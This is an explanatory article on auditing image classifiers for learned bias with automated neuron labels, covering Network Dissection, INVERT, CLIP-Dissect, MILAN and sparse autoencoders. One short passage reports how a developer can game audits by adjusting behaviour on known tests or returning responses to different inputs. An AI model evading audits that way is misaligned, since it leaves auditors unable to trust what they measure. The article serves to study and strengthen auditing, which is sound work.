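# Using Automated Neuron Labels to Audit Classifiers for Learned Bias

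## What neuron labels are and what a bias audit must show

A neuron label is a short description of what activates one part of a trained neural network, such as "dog faces" or "green foliage". Researchers first wrote labels like these to understand how networks work, but labels can also help an auditor check a classifier for learned bias, which is a dependence of its output on something that should not influence it. If software can label the parts of the network, the auditor can read the labels and look for things that should not affect the decision. A suspicious label is not enough to show that the classifier is biased, and labels help with only some of the remaining steps in the audit.

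### From picture to class score

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In the common convolutional design, the first layer slides a set of small filters across this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the nearby numbers by its weights and adds the results, producing a map of where its pattern occurs in the picture. Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. The last layers combine the results into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the right class tends to score highest, so the network can learn a pattern that helps with this whether or not the pattern belongs to the class.

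*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of the 512 filters in the last of its 13 convolutional layers activates on airplanes, although no training picture had the label "airplane"; the nearest classes were places such as "hangar" and "runway". A simple threshold on this filter's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

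That filter is a unit, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines as any part of a network that gives a single number, its activation, for an input. A unit may be one neuron, one channel (the output of one filter), a direction (a weighted mix of neurons), or a sparse autoencoder feature, which comes from a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many rarely active parts. To label a unit, the auditor records its activations on a collection of images, the probe set, and picks out the exemplars, the images that activate it most strongly (often fifteen). The label is a word or phrase stating what makes the unit activate. The paper says a good label describes both which inputs produce a high activation and which do not.

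People first labelled units by looking at the image patches that activated each one most and writing down what they saw. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this by matching units against a fixed list of concepts, so it could not produce a label outside the list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the list with free text. In 2023 researchers introduced agents, language models that run experiments on a system before describing it. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built the first agent that could work with images in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). They considered earlier labels useful for little beyond generating hypotheses, but their own agent still needed a person to steer it away from confirmation bias and small samples. Since then, more autonomy has not clearly produced better answers. In *Pitfalls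 in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) explained components of language models about as well as the same model did when given a fixed batch of results all at once. Some of the agent's agreement with human experts may also have come from memory of the experts' published papers.

### A classifier that learned the background

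*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers that tell bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis apart, using generated photorealistic training images in which each breed usually has its own background. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one half of the training data are in jungle and the other 3% are on a beach. Dachshunds are paired with mountains in the same proportion, labradors with snow and corgis with desert. In the other half, the figure is 87%. The test images shuffle the pairs, so that every bulldog is on a mountain and every corgi is in jungle. ResNet18, a small standard network, got 65.65% of the test images right after ordinary training, where guessing would give 25%, and its mistakes suggested that it was relying on the backgrounds.

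Suppose an auditor examines such a classifier and finds a unit in its last convolutional layer that a program has labelled "jungle".

### Three meanings of learned bias

The jungle is a spurious feature, meaning that it appears with the class in the training data but isn't part of the class. "Learned bias" can mean that a classifier uses a spurious feature. It can also mean that the classifier uses a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not affect the decision. If the photographs also showed the dogs' owners, and the corgi score rose whenever the owner was a woman, the classifier would be biased in this sense. The term can also refer to unequal error rates, as when the classifier misidentifies a larger share of older owners' dogs.

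A classifier can make unequal errors across groups without using the attribute, for example because the pictures of one group are fewer or worse. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) studied a skin-condition classifier that missed acne more often in older patients. The model clearly encoded age, but when they retrained it to encode more or less age information, the inequality did not change reliably with it (a rank correlation of −0.18, p = 0.07, which leaves room for a weak link). An auditor who had found an "older skin" unit in that model might have labeled it accurately but wrongly blamed it for the unequal errors.

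Two sets of their chest X-ray models encoded about the same amount of age information. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of a patient's life in the models trained on age-balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on deliberately skewed data. The amount of information a network encodes about an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how the network uses that information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues had already written in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) that it was unclear how one could establish that a model uses such information.

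So inspecting the network's internals can reveal possible uses of a spurious feature or a sensitive attribute, but not unequal error rates, which are a property of outputs. In a closely related experiment on small simulated classifiers, Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) had an auditor estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to the hidden layers reduced the estimate's error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was large enough to learn from them.

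### Four claims

To get from the word "jungle" to a finding of bias, the auditor has to support four claims:

1. The label fits the unit.
2. The classifier relies on the unit.
3. The reliance changes outputs on realistic inputs.
4. The change is unwanted.

A label can match every exemplar and still be wrong. The fifteen strongest images for the "jungle" unit may all show jungle while the unit also activates, a little less strongly, on lawns, hedges and a green sofa. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets activates on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits all three, so anyone who sees only these exemplars will accept it, but it also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the unit. If the "jungle" unit responds to greenery in general, an auditor who replaces the jungle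 pictures with lawns won't fix the problem, because lawns activate the unit too.

Even if the label is exactly right and the unit activates only for jungle, the classifier may not use it. Ablation tests this by switching the unit off, or fixing its value, and measuring how the scores change. Bau and colleagues tried this in the scene classifier for the class "ski resort". Switching off the four most important of the 512 units, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Switching off the 492 least important units left accuracy at 77.7%. An auditor would therefore learn almost nothing about how the network recognises ski resorts from an accurate label on one of those 492 units. If the "jungle" unit matters as little for recognising bulldogs, switching it off will not change the bulldog score.

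Setting the unit to zero may instead lower the bulldog score without changing any of the classifier's answers. The drop shows that the classifier relies on the unit, but ablation may produce a combination of activations that no photograph would, so the auditor also has to alter the picture. If the same bulldogs are placed on a beach, their faces and build may keep the bulldog score well above the other three, and the classifier will still label them all as bulldogs. In that case the reliance is real but has no consequence anyone would meet in use. In the network that scored 65.65% on shuffled backgrounds, reliance on the background evidently did change answers.

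Examining the inside of the network can't establish whether the change is unwanted. A snow unit could have the same label and the same size of effect in a classifier that uses snow to recognize ski resorts, which is reasonable, and in one that uses it to call dogs labradors, which is not. Lynch and colleagues point out that people use context too, and that spurious features are not always harmful. They consider a spurious feature harmful when it is enough on its own to trigger the class. By that standard, a classifier that labels an empty stretch of jungle "bulldog" has failed. The case is more debatable when a classifier recognizes a blurred bulldog only because of the jungle background, and it depends on whether bulldogs and jungle will still appear together where the classifier is used.

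Sensitive attributes raise the same difficulty, with more at stake. Breast cancer is more common in women, and a diagnostic model that ignores sex may be less accurate. Brown and colleagues therefore call an effect of age or sex a shortcut only if it alters fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user define "considerably".

### Why look inside at all

Comparing error rates is simpler than any of this and measures outcomes directly, but it needs test data in which someone has already marked the suspected attribute. If the dog classifier is tested on pictures held back from its own training set, nearly every bulldog will again be standing in jungle, so accuracy will look good for all four breeds. The comparison will reveal the fault only if someone thought of backgrounds and recorded them.

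Such records are scarce in medical AI. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age. Even detailed records can miss groups on which a classifier does badly. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts on a set of 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded factors, then grouped the test images by learned features instead of by the records. Accuracy was 0.80 for the worst recorded group and 0.61 for the worst discovered group. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the grouping also used the classifier's predictions, and the group at 0.61 consists almost entirely of images that the classifier had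 called positive. The next worst discovered group, at 0.76, is stronger evidence of a gap in the records, because pacemakers were among its distinguishing features and the researchers needed annotations from elsewhere to see this. They could not fully explain several other groups with any factor they had.

Neuron labels are attractive for bias audits because they may name an attribute that nobody suspected. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, object that tests for concepts chosen in advance leave the rest of the network unexamined, and that it may contain other spurious concepts. Their system labels the units and sorts them into valid, spurious and unexpected. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, also work without annotations of the suspected bias. They use only the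 ordinary class labels to rank concepts inside an image classifier by how the concepts relate to its mistakes, and the spurious directions they find need not match any recorded attribute.

### What access the audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations, and white-box access is full access to the system, including its weights. To label neurons, an auditor needs their activations on images the auditor chooses. Ablation requires more access, because the auditor must change a value partway through the network and let the computation finish. The auditor therefore needs either the weights or an arrangement to run the experiment on the owner's machines without receiving a copy.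 The test with altered photographs needs only black-box access. To judge whether the effect is unwanted, the auditor must know how people will use the classifier.

An auditor can sometimes find a bias from a classifier's outputs alone. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted a bias in a small network that predicts deaths from brain haemorrhage among simulated patients. They did this by under-recording deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, found the subgroup in all six runs in which it could do calculations, and it did as well with the network's predictions as with its weights. However, that network has eleven named inputs whose combinations can be searched, whereas a photograph has no named input for a feature such as "jungle".

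*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes attributes an image model might rely on, generates or edits pictures to test them, and sees only the model's output scores. The paper reports that CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, recognises teachers by their classroom backgrounds, and that an object detector for driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Neuron labels are therefore one of several ways to find suspected biases. Their advantage is that they start from what the network has learned, whereas an agent that sees only outputs has to think of the attribute or notice it in high-scoring images.

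Internal access matters more when the auditor cannot trust the outputs. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a system's behaviour on them without fixing the flaw. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. Their detector did no better than chance when it had only the predictions, however many queries it had. It improved as they gave it the raw scores and then the hidden layers.

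## Choosing the units and the images that probe them

Someone had to choose which of the dog classifier's units to label and which images to show the network before the auditor could read the label "jungle". Both choices limit what an auditor can learn from the labels.

### Choosing a layer

Units in early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and units in late layers to objects and living things. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, measured this in four vision transformers, networks that split a picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. They recorded activations on 113,305 images and had a program give each unit the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. After they dropped the weaker matches, a little over 300 of the 768 units in each layer still had a label. Colours were the main category in the first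 layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Many units in early layers also shared the same label. In one model, 19 first-layer units were labelled "green".

Nineteen "green" units would help little with the dog classifier, because a jungle, a lawn and a green leash might activate all of them. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) focus *LINE*, their labelling method for vision models, on the deeper layers, which they consider critical for safety audits. But the last layer isn't always the best place to look for backgrounds. Dorszewski and colleagues found that labels for places and buildings peaked in the middle layers of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model from Meta. If the suspected bias is itself a colour, such as the tint of one hospital's camera, an early layer may show it more clearly.

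The auditor should also label the neurons of the finished classifier, even if its developers started from a general-purpose model that already has labels. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained such models further on bird species or blood cells, the neurons generally encoded fewer different concepts, and the remaining concepts shifted towards the new task.

In many classifiers, including the widely used convolutional network ResNet50, the last layer before the class scores has a practical advantage. Each of its units connects to each class by a single weight, so the score is a plain sum:

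score(bulldog) = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the first unit's activation, w₁ is the weight connecting that unit to the bulldog class, and b is a constant. If the "jungle" unit has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.8, it adds 2.4 to the bulldog score. The auditor can sort the units by these contributions and start with the labels of the units that contribute most. A unit in an earlier layer has no such weight, because its effect on the score passes through later layers, which can amplify or cancel it.

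### Reducing a map to one number

For a picture of standard size, each channel in ResNet50's last convolutional layer produces a 7 × 7 map of 49 activations. To rank pictures by activation, the auditor has to pool each map into one number, often by averaging, as Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) do in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*.

Averaging an activation map hides small objects. Suppose a watermark in the corner of one picture produces an activation of 49 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, while a faint texture across another picture produces 1 everywhere. Both maps average 1, so the two pictures rank equally, even though their maximums are 49 and 1. An auditor looking for text overlays or other small objects should rank by the maximum as well. In ResNet50 the average is still right for the sum above, because the network itself averages these maps before it computes the class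 scores.

Either way, the pooled number no longer shows where in the picture the unit activated. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, rank single map positions instead of pooling and cut out the patch of picture around each. But crops can be hard to recognise. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame cropping for the poor results of an earlier labelling method, which produced descriptions as vague as "various perched creatures". Keeping the whole picture and laying the map over it as a heatmap is safer.

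### Units with more than one meaning

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples from the layer of ResNet50 just before the class scores. One unit activated strongly on lipstick and wild boars, and the other on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

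The usual explanation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also gives, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features have to share units. Suppose a layer has two units and three features. It could represent jungle by the activations (1, 0), snow by (0, 1) and a leash by (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then activates for jungle and, less strongly, for leashes. The leash has no unit of its own, but later layers can still detect it from the combination of the two activations.

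An auditor who labels these two units one at a time will probably call them "jungle" and "snow" and miss that the classifier represents leashes. Switching off either unit would remove only half of the leash signal and would also damage the signal for jungle or snow.

*VisionLogic* (2025) reports, from visual inspection of a ResNet and a vision transformer, that one unit can cover several concepts and several units can cover the same concept. In its examples, the transformer spread each concept over more units than the ResNet did. An auditor can look for units that share a concept by comparing their exemplars, but Dreyer and colleagues warn that units with similar meanings may have different functions. For example, a classifier may need to distinguish a zebra's stripes from those of a striped fish.

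Some features are more likely than others to get their own unit. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, model a network as having limited capacity to keep features apart. In their model, the features that most reduce the network's errors get units that respond to almost nothing else, while the rest stay mixed together or spread thinly over many units. If that is right, a background that appears with 97% of the bulldogs has a good chance of getting its own unit. Something rare in the training data, such as a wheelchair, probably does not, and audits for unfair treatment often look for rare things.

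### How many units have one meaning

There is no agreed count of the units that respond to a single visual feature, because the count depends on the test. Dravid and colleagues made one of the largest recent attempts, on vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. They separated the units that recur in independently trained models from those that don't, and drew five sets of 100 from each group at each model size. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge, with the help of heatmaps, whether a single visual feature explained all of the 20 images that activated each unit most. As models grew, the share of single-feature units rose among the recurring units and fell among the others.

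Recurring units are also a smaller minority in larger networks. By the study's growth rates, a network with ten times as many units has only about three to five times as many recurring ones. A larger classifier therefore gives the auditor more clean units in total, but a single label is a poor fit for a growing majority of its units.

GPT-5.4 was a good but imperfect judge. In a separate check, it saw a unit's top 20 images and then had to pick out which of ten new images would activate the unit. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also called fewer units pure when it saw more exemplars, and the share it called pure began to level off at around 20 exemplars. An auditor who looks at only five images per unit will therefore overestimate how many units are pure. The number of meanings a unit has also depends on how broadly concepts are defined. Dravid and colleagues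 point out that a unit for cats and dogs has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if it is a species.

Older figures vary widely. Bouanani and colleagues report that only about 20% of units were explainable by the criteria of FALCON, a 2023 method. Dorszewski and colleagues cite a user study from the same year in which 55–80% of the labels fitted and 20–30% of units had no simple label.

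The problem may be worst in the layers auditors most want to read. Gupta and Kumar took the 50 image patches that most activated each unit in the last two blocks of a ResNet50. They scored how well the patches fell into separate clusters, whether the clusters matched object classes, and whether CLIP could give each cluster a distinct name, then multiplied the three scores into an index. The last block scored much higher than the one before it. However, the index is higher for mixtures of nameable objects, which are more likely in late layers, so it would miss an earlier unit that mixes unnamed textures. The correction for chance clustering is also weak because it compares the patches with rotated copies of the same data, and rotation doesn't change the distances between patches.

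### Replacing the units with a sparse autoencoder

An auditor can turn to a sparse autoencoder in the hope that each of its units has one meaning. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. They apply it to language models, but the steps are the same for pictures:

1. Run many pictures through the classifier and save the chosen layer's activations, a list of *d* numbers for each picture or patch.
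2. Multiply the list by a matrix of learned weights and add constants, to get a longer list of *k* numbers.
3. Set most of these to zero, for example by keeping only the few largest. The numbers that remain are the activations of the new units, c₁ to cₖ.
4. Rebuild the original list as b + c₁f₁ + … + cₖfₖ, where each f is a learned direction belonging to one new unit and b is a constant.
5. Adjust all the weights to shrink the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt list. Some versions add a penalty on the total activation of the new units.

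In the layer with two units and three features, the autoencoder could learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It could then rebuild a picture of a leash from the first two new units, with a total activation of 1.4, or from the third alone, with a total of 1. The penalty is lower for the third, so the leash gets a unit that the auditor can label.

The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on DINOv2, each replacing the layer's 768 units with 6,144 new ones. They fed the rebuilt activations to a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured its accuracy. They also scored how alike each unit's top images were, to gauge whether it had one meaning.

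| Units | Similarity of top images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6% |
| TopK (keeps only the largest activations) | 47.6 | 82.2% |
| Matching Pursuit (picks units one after another) | 56.9 | 82.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cut-off for each unit) | 22.6 | 84.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% |

The lost accuracy matters because the new units represent the rebuilt activations. If the classifier's bias lies in the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild, no label will cover it. JumpReLU kept the accuracy, but its units were less coherent than the original ones.

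DUNE, the researchers' own method, splits a unit into subunits without using an autoencoder. For the inputs that activate the unit most, it works out which units in the layer below were responsible for the activation, groups the inputs by that pattern, and gives each group a subunit. The subunits add up exactly to the original unit, so the classifier's outputs don't change. Because DUNE splits one unit at a time, a concept that the network spreads over many units is still divided among many subunits.

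Concepts also seem harder to separate in images than in text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both. At one middle layer, the autoencoder's units scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text on a measure of how far each unit has a single meaning.

Sparse autoencoders also give the auditor more work. In the DINOv2 example, there are eight times as many units to label. One training run also finds only some of the features in the layer. Gadgil and colleagues combine several runs, which made it easier to remove spurious correlations in their language-model tests, but each run adds a full set of units. Some new units almost never activate, which leaves few exemplars to label them from. Such a unit may be useless, or it may detect something missing from the auditor's pictures.

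### Choosing the probe images

If the probe set contains no wheelchairs, a program that labels units from their exemplars can't produce the label "wheelchair". Bağcı and colleagues say that the choice of probe set defines which concepts a method can extract. An auditor who wants to find units for faces needs pictures with visible faces.

Including a few examples of a concept in the probe set may not be enough for a unit's label to reflect it. Suppose a unit activates equally strongly for pickup trucks and wheelchairs, and the probe set holds 2,000 pictures of trucks and 5 of wheelchairs. The ranking of these 2,005 pictures is random, and there is a 96% probability that the top 15 are all trucks. The label will then be "pickup trucks", and an auditor checking whether the classifier treats disabled people differently will pass over the unit.

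The simplest remedy is to add pictures of the suspected attributes. With 500 pictures of wheelchairs in the probe set, the auditor can expect three among the top 15, and the chance of seeing none drops to about 3.5%. Where photographs are scarce, an image generator can supply them, as in *LINE*, although Zaigrajew and colleagues caution that generators may be bad at specialised images, such as medical ones. Auditors can't add pictures of an attribute they haven't thought of, but a broad probe set offers some protection against missing it.

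Adding wheelchair images won't help if wheelchairs activate the unit a little less than trucks do. If trucks produce activations from 6 to 10 and wheelchairs from 4 to 6, the top 15 images will show only trucks, however many wheelchairs are added. The auditor has to sample from the middle of the range too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in a language model, different concepts tended to occupy different ranges of the same unit's activation, with limited overlap.

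Pictures that barely activate the unit are also useful. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit for cartons that a program may label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. For each exemplar, they find the most similar picture that activates the unit less than average. If that picture shows a cat without a carton, the cat in the exemplar was incidental.

The auditor should also use different pictures for labelling and testing. If a unit was labelled "cat" because its exemplars contain cats, checking the label against those same exemplars will confirm it even if it is wrong. Test pictures from the same source as the exemplars have the same gaps, so it is better to take them from a second source.

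Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a unit's label can depend on the source of the sentences used to probe it. They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on four collections of sentences: Quora questions, two sets from Wikipedia, and novels. The Quora sentences that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, and in the novels they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone using only one of these collections would have given the unit a clear but misleading label.

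Unit 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated 25 randomly chosen units and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units, 82% of the sets for random mixtures of all the units, and 14% of randomly drawn sets. So a pattern in a unit's top sentences is weak evidence that the unit stands for anything in particular. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

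The 2021 study recommends testing on several datasets. Mixing sources in one large collection helps less because all of a unit's top examples might still come from one source, as *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges. The 2021 experiment used only text and left images to later work, but the check is easy to run on an image classifier. The auditor of the dog classifier could rank street scenes and photographs of living rooms by the "jungle" unit's activation. If hedges and a green sofa rank highest, with activations close to those for jungle, the unit responds to green things in general.

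## Producing the labels

A labelling program needs a source of candidate labels and a way to score how well each candidate fits the unit's activations. Older programs take candidates from a fixed list. Newer ones use another neural network to write candidates in free text, which allows a wider range of labels, but that network may have learned biases of its own.

### Comparing activation maps with drawn masks

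For *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues merged several collections of pictures in which people had outlined concepts. The result, Broden, covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. A pixel can belong to several concepts at once: one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method has five steps:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's activation at every position of its map.
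2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and keep the pixels above the threshold. They form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the unit's mask and the concept's outline, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. The counts run over the whole collection. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
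5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose the mask of the dog classifier's "jungle" unit covers 10,000 pixels, people outlined 40,000 pixels of jungle, and 8,000 pixels lie in both. Together the two areas cover 42,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 42,000 = 0.19. If people also outlined 100,000 pixels of grass and the unit's mask contains 1,500 of them, the IoU for grass is 1,500 / 108,500 = 0.014. The unit gets the label "jungle" because jungle has the higher IoU.

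A cut-off of 0.04 can be too high for backgrounds, even though a perfect match scores 1. The unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels, however much space the concept takes up. If jungle filled a fifth of all pixels in the dog classifier's training pictures, a unit that activated only on jungle would score at most 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025 and get no label. An auditor looking for backgrounds should therefore check the best-matching concept for each unit, even when its score is below the cut-off.

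Bau and colleagues also checked how easily a match arises by chance. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of the same units, which preserved all the information in the layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%. This is somewhat reassuring after the BERT experiment, in which people saw patterns in random mixtures about as often as in real units. A random mixture is evidently less likely to match a specific outlined concept than to show some pattern.

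The fixed list of concepts causes most of the method's errors. If the right concept isn't in Broden, the unit scores badly on everything or gets the nearest substitute. The method labeled one unit "crosswalk", for example, when a person had described it as "horizontal lines". An auditor of a driving system could spend a long time investigating that label. Adding a concept requires someone to outline it in new pictures. Broden also includes only concepts with at least ten examples.

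### Separating pictures with and without a concept

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, did away with the outlines. Their method, INVERT, needs to know only which concepts each picture contains. It pools each activation map into one number and scores a concept by how well that number separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it:

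AUC = (pairs in which the picture with the concept has the higher activation) / (all pairs)

Each pair has one picture with the concept and one without. If two jungle pictures have activations of 5 and 2, and three other pictures have 4, 1 and 0, there are six pairs. The jungle picture has the higher activation in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. A unit unrelated to jungle would score about 0.5.

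INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many combinations to try them all, so it uses a beam search. It keeps the few best single concepts, adds one more concept to each, keeps the few best results, and repeats this up to a set length. Combined labels suit polysemantic units. The unit for lipstick and wild boars could get both names joined by OR, whereas *Network Dissection* would label it with only the better match.

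Without a minimum coverage requirement, the search tends to produce narrow labels. For one unit in a small network, the best three-concept label was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of the pictures. When the researchers required a label to cover at least 1% of the pictures, they got a broader one, built from public transport and motor vehicles with cars excluded, and the AUC fell to 0.82. The broader label is often more useful for an audit, because without the requirement a unit for jungle might be labelled with the name of a single animal that people photograph there.

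The label for a unit in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet also depended on the list of concepts. INVERT labelled the unit "African chameleon" when it could choose from the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so an auditor should find it, but anyone with only the original list would have overlooked it. The researchers knew from earlier work that ImageNet classifiers pick up Chinese watermarks. An auditor can test for a concept by adding it to the list, but has to suspect it first.

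INVERT also tests whether a unit's activations differ significantly between pictures with and without the concept. This test overstates the evidence if it ignores how many concepts the program tried. At the usual 5% level, about 74 of 1,473 concepts would pass by chance for a unit that responded to none of them, and the search reports the best one.

### Letting CLIP judge the pictures

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for people to annotate the pictures at all. They used CLIP, which turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP's training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together, so the similarity between two embeddings indicates how well a word describes a picture. The method has three steps:

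1. Compute the similarity between every probe picture and every word on a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Record the unit's average activation for every picture.
3. Choose the word whose similarities best match the activations.

The result depends heavily on how "best match" is defined. Simple measures did poorly, probably because they gave too much weight to pictures that barely activate the unit. The best of the four that Oikarinen and Weng tried gives a word t the score

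score(t) = Σ log[1 − w(x)(1 − p(t | x))] − λ log p(t)

The sum runs over all probe pictures x. The weight w(x) is the probability that the picture counts as one of the unit's exemplars. CLIP's similarities give p(t | x), the probability of the word given the picture, and p(t), the word's overall probability. The constant λ sets the strength of the last term.

Suppose "jungle" has a probability of 0.5 for a picture. If the picture is certainly an exemplar (w = 1), it contributes log 0.5 = −0.69 to the word's score. If it is probably not one (w = 0.1), it contributes log 0.95 = −0.05, and if it doesn't activate the unit at all, it contributes nothing. The score therefore depends mostly on how well the word fits the strong exemplars. The last term lowers the score of words that suit almost any picture.

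CLIP-Dissect labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet50 in four minutes. An auditor can check for wheelchairs by adding "wheelchair" to its word list, whereas *Network Dissection* would need outlines of wheelchairs in at least ten pictures. A 2020 version of *Network Dissection* replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network that marks objects in pictures. Oikarinen and Weng point out that this version's list is limited to the concepts the segmentation model learned.

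CLIP-Dissect can confuse an object with its background because it averages the activation map and compares whole pictures, without recording where the unit was active. If every strong exemplar shows a bulldog in a jungle, "bulldog" and "jungle" both fit, and the label depends on which word CLIP scores higher. Only pictures that contain one without the other can correct the choice. Oikarinen and Weng also found that the method sometimes gives a unit a label that is too abstract.

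CLIP's own biases can also get into the labels. Li and colleagues found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, so a unit that responds to classrooms could be labelled "teacher". CLIP also gives every word some similarity to every picture, so the program can pick a word for something that no probe picture shows. This is an exception to the rule that a program can't name what is missing from the exemplars, and Oikarinen and Weng present it as a strength. But an auditor should treat such a label as a guess until pictures of the thing itself have confirmed it.

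### Writing a description

A single word often can't express what a unit does. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a unit that activated on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals. Any sensible list of one-word labels would include "grass" and "animal", but neither describes this unit accurately. The paper's method, MILAN, labels units with phrases instead.

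For each unit, MILAN takes the 15 pictures that activate it most and marks the regions where the activation is above the unit's 99th percentile. These regions are the exemplars, E. It then looks for the description d that maximises

score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these exemplars with d. The second measures how likely a person is to use d regardless of the unit. Subtracting the second term favours specific wording, because vague descriptions are common across units.

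Suppose the exemplars show jungle, and the candidates are "plants" and "jungle leaves". People would describe these regions as "plants" with probability 0.05 and as "jungle leaves" with probability 0.03. On the first term alone, "plants" wins. But people use "plants" for 2% of all units and "jungle leaves" for only 0.01%. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

- "plants": −3.00 + 0.78 = −2.21
- "jungle leaves": −3.51 + 1.84 = −1.66

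The specific description now scores higher. It is 200 times rarer, and at a weight of 0.2 that makes up for fitting only about a third as well. At a weight of 1, the same rarity would make up for fitting 200 times worse. A weight of 1 also produces clumsy phrases, because it penalises common words such as "the". MILAN further limits these problems by first collecting 50 descriptions that score well on p(d | E) and applying the formula only to those.

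To estimate both probabilities, the researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks and showed each unit's exemplars to three people, who wrote down what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions to estimate p(d | E), and a small language model on the text of the descriptions alone to estimate p(d).

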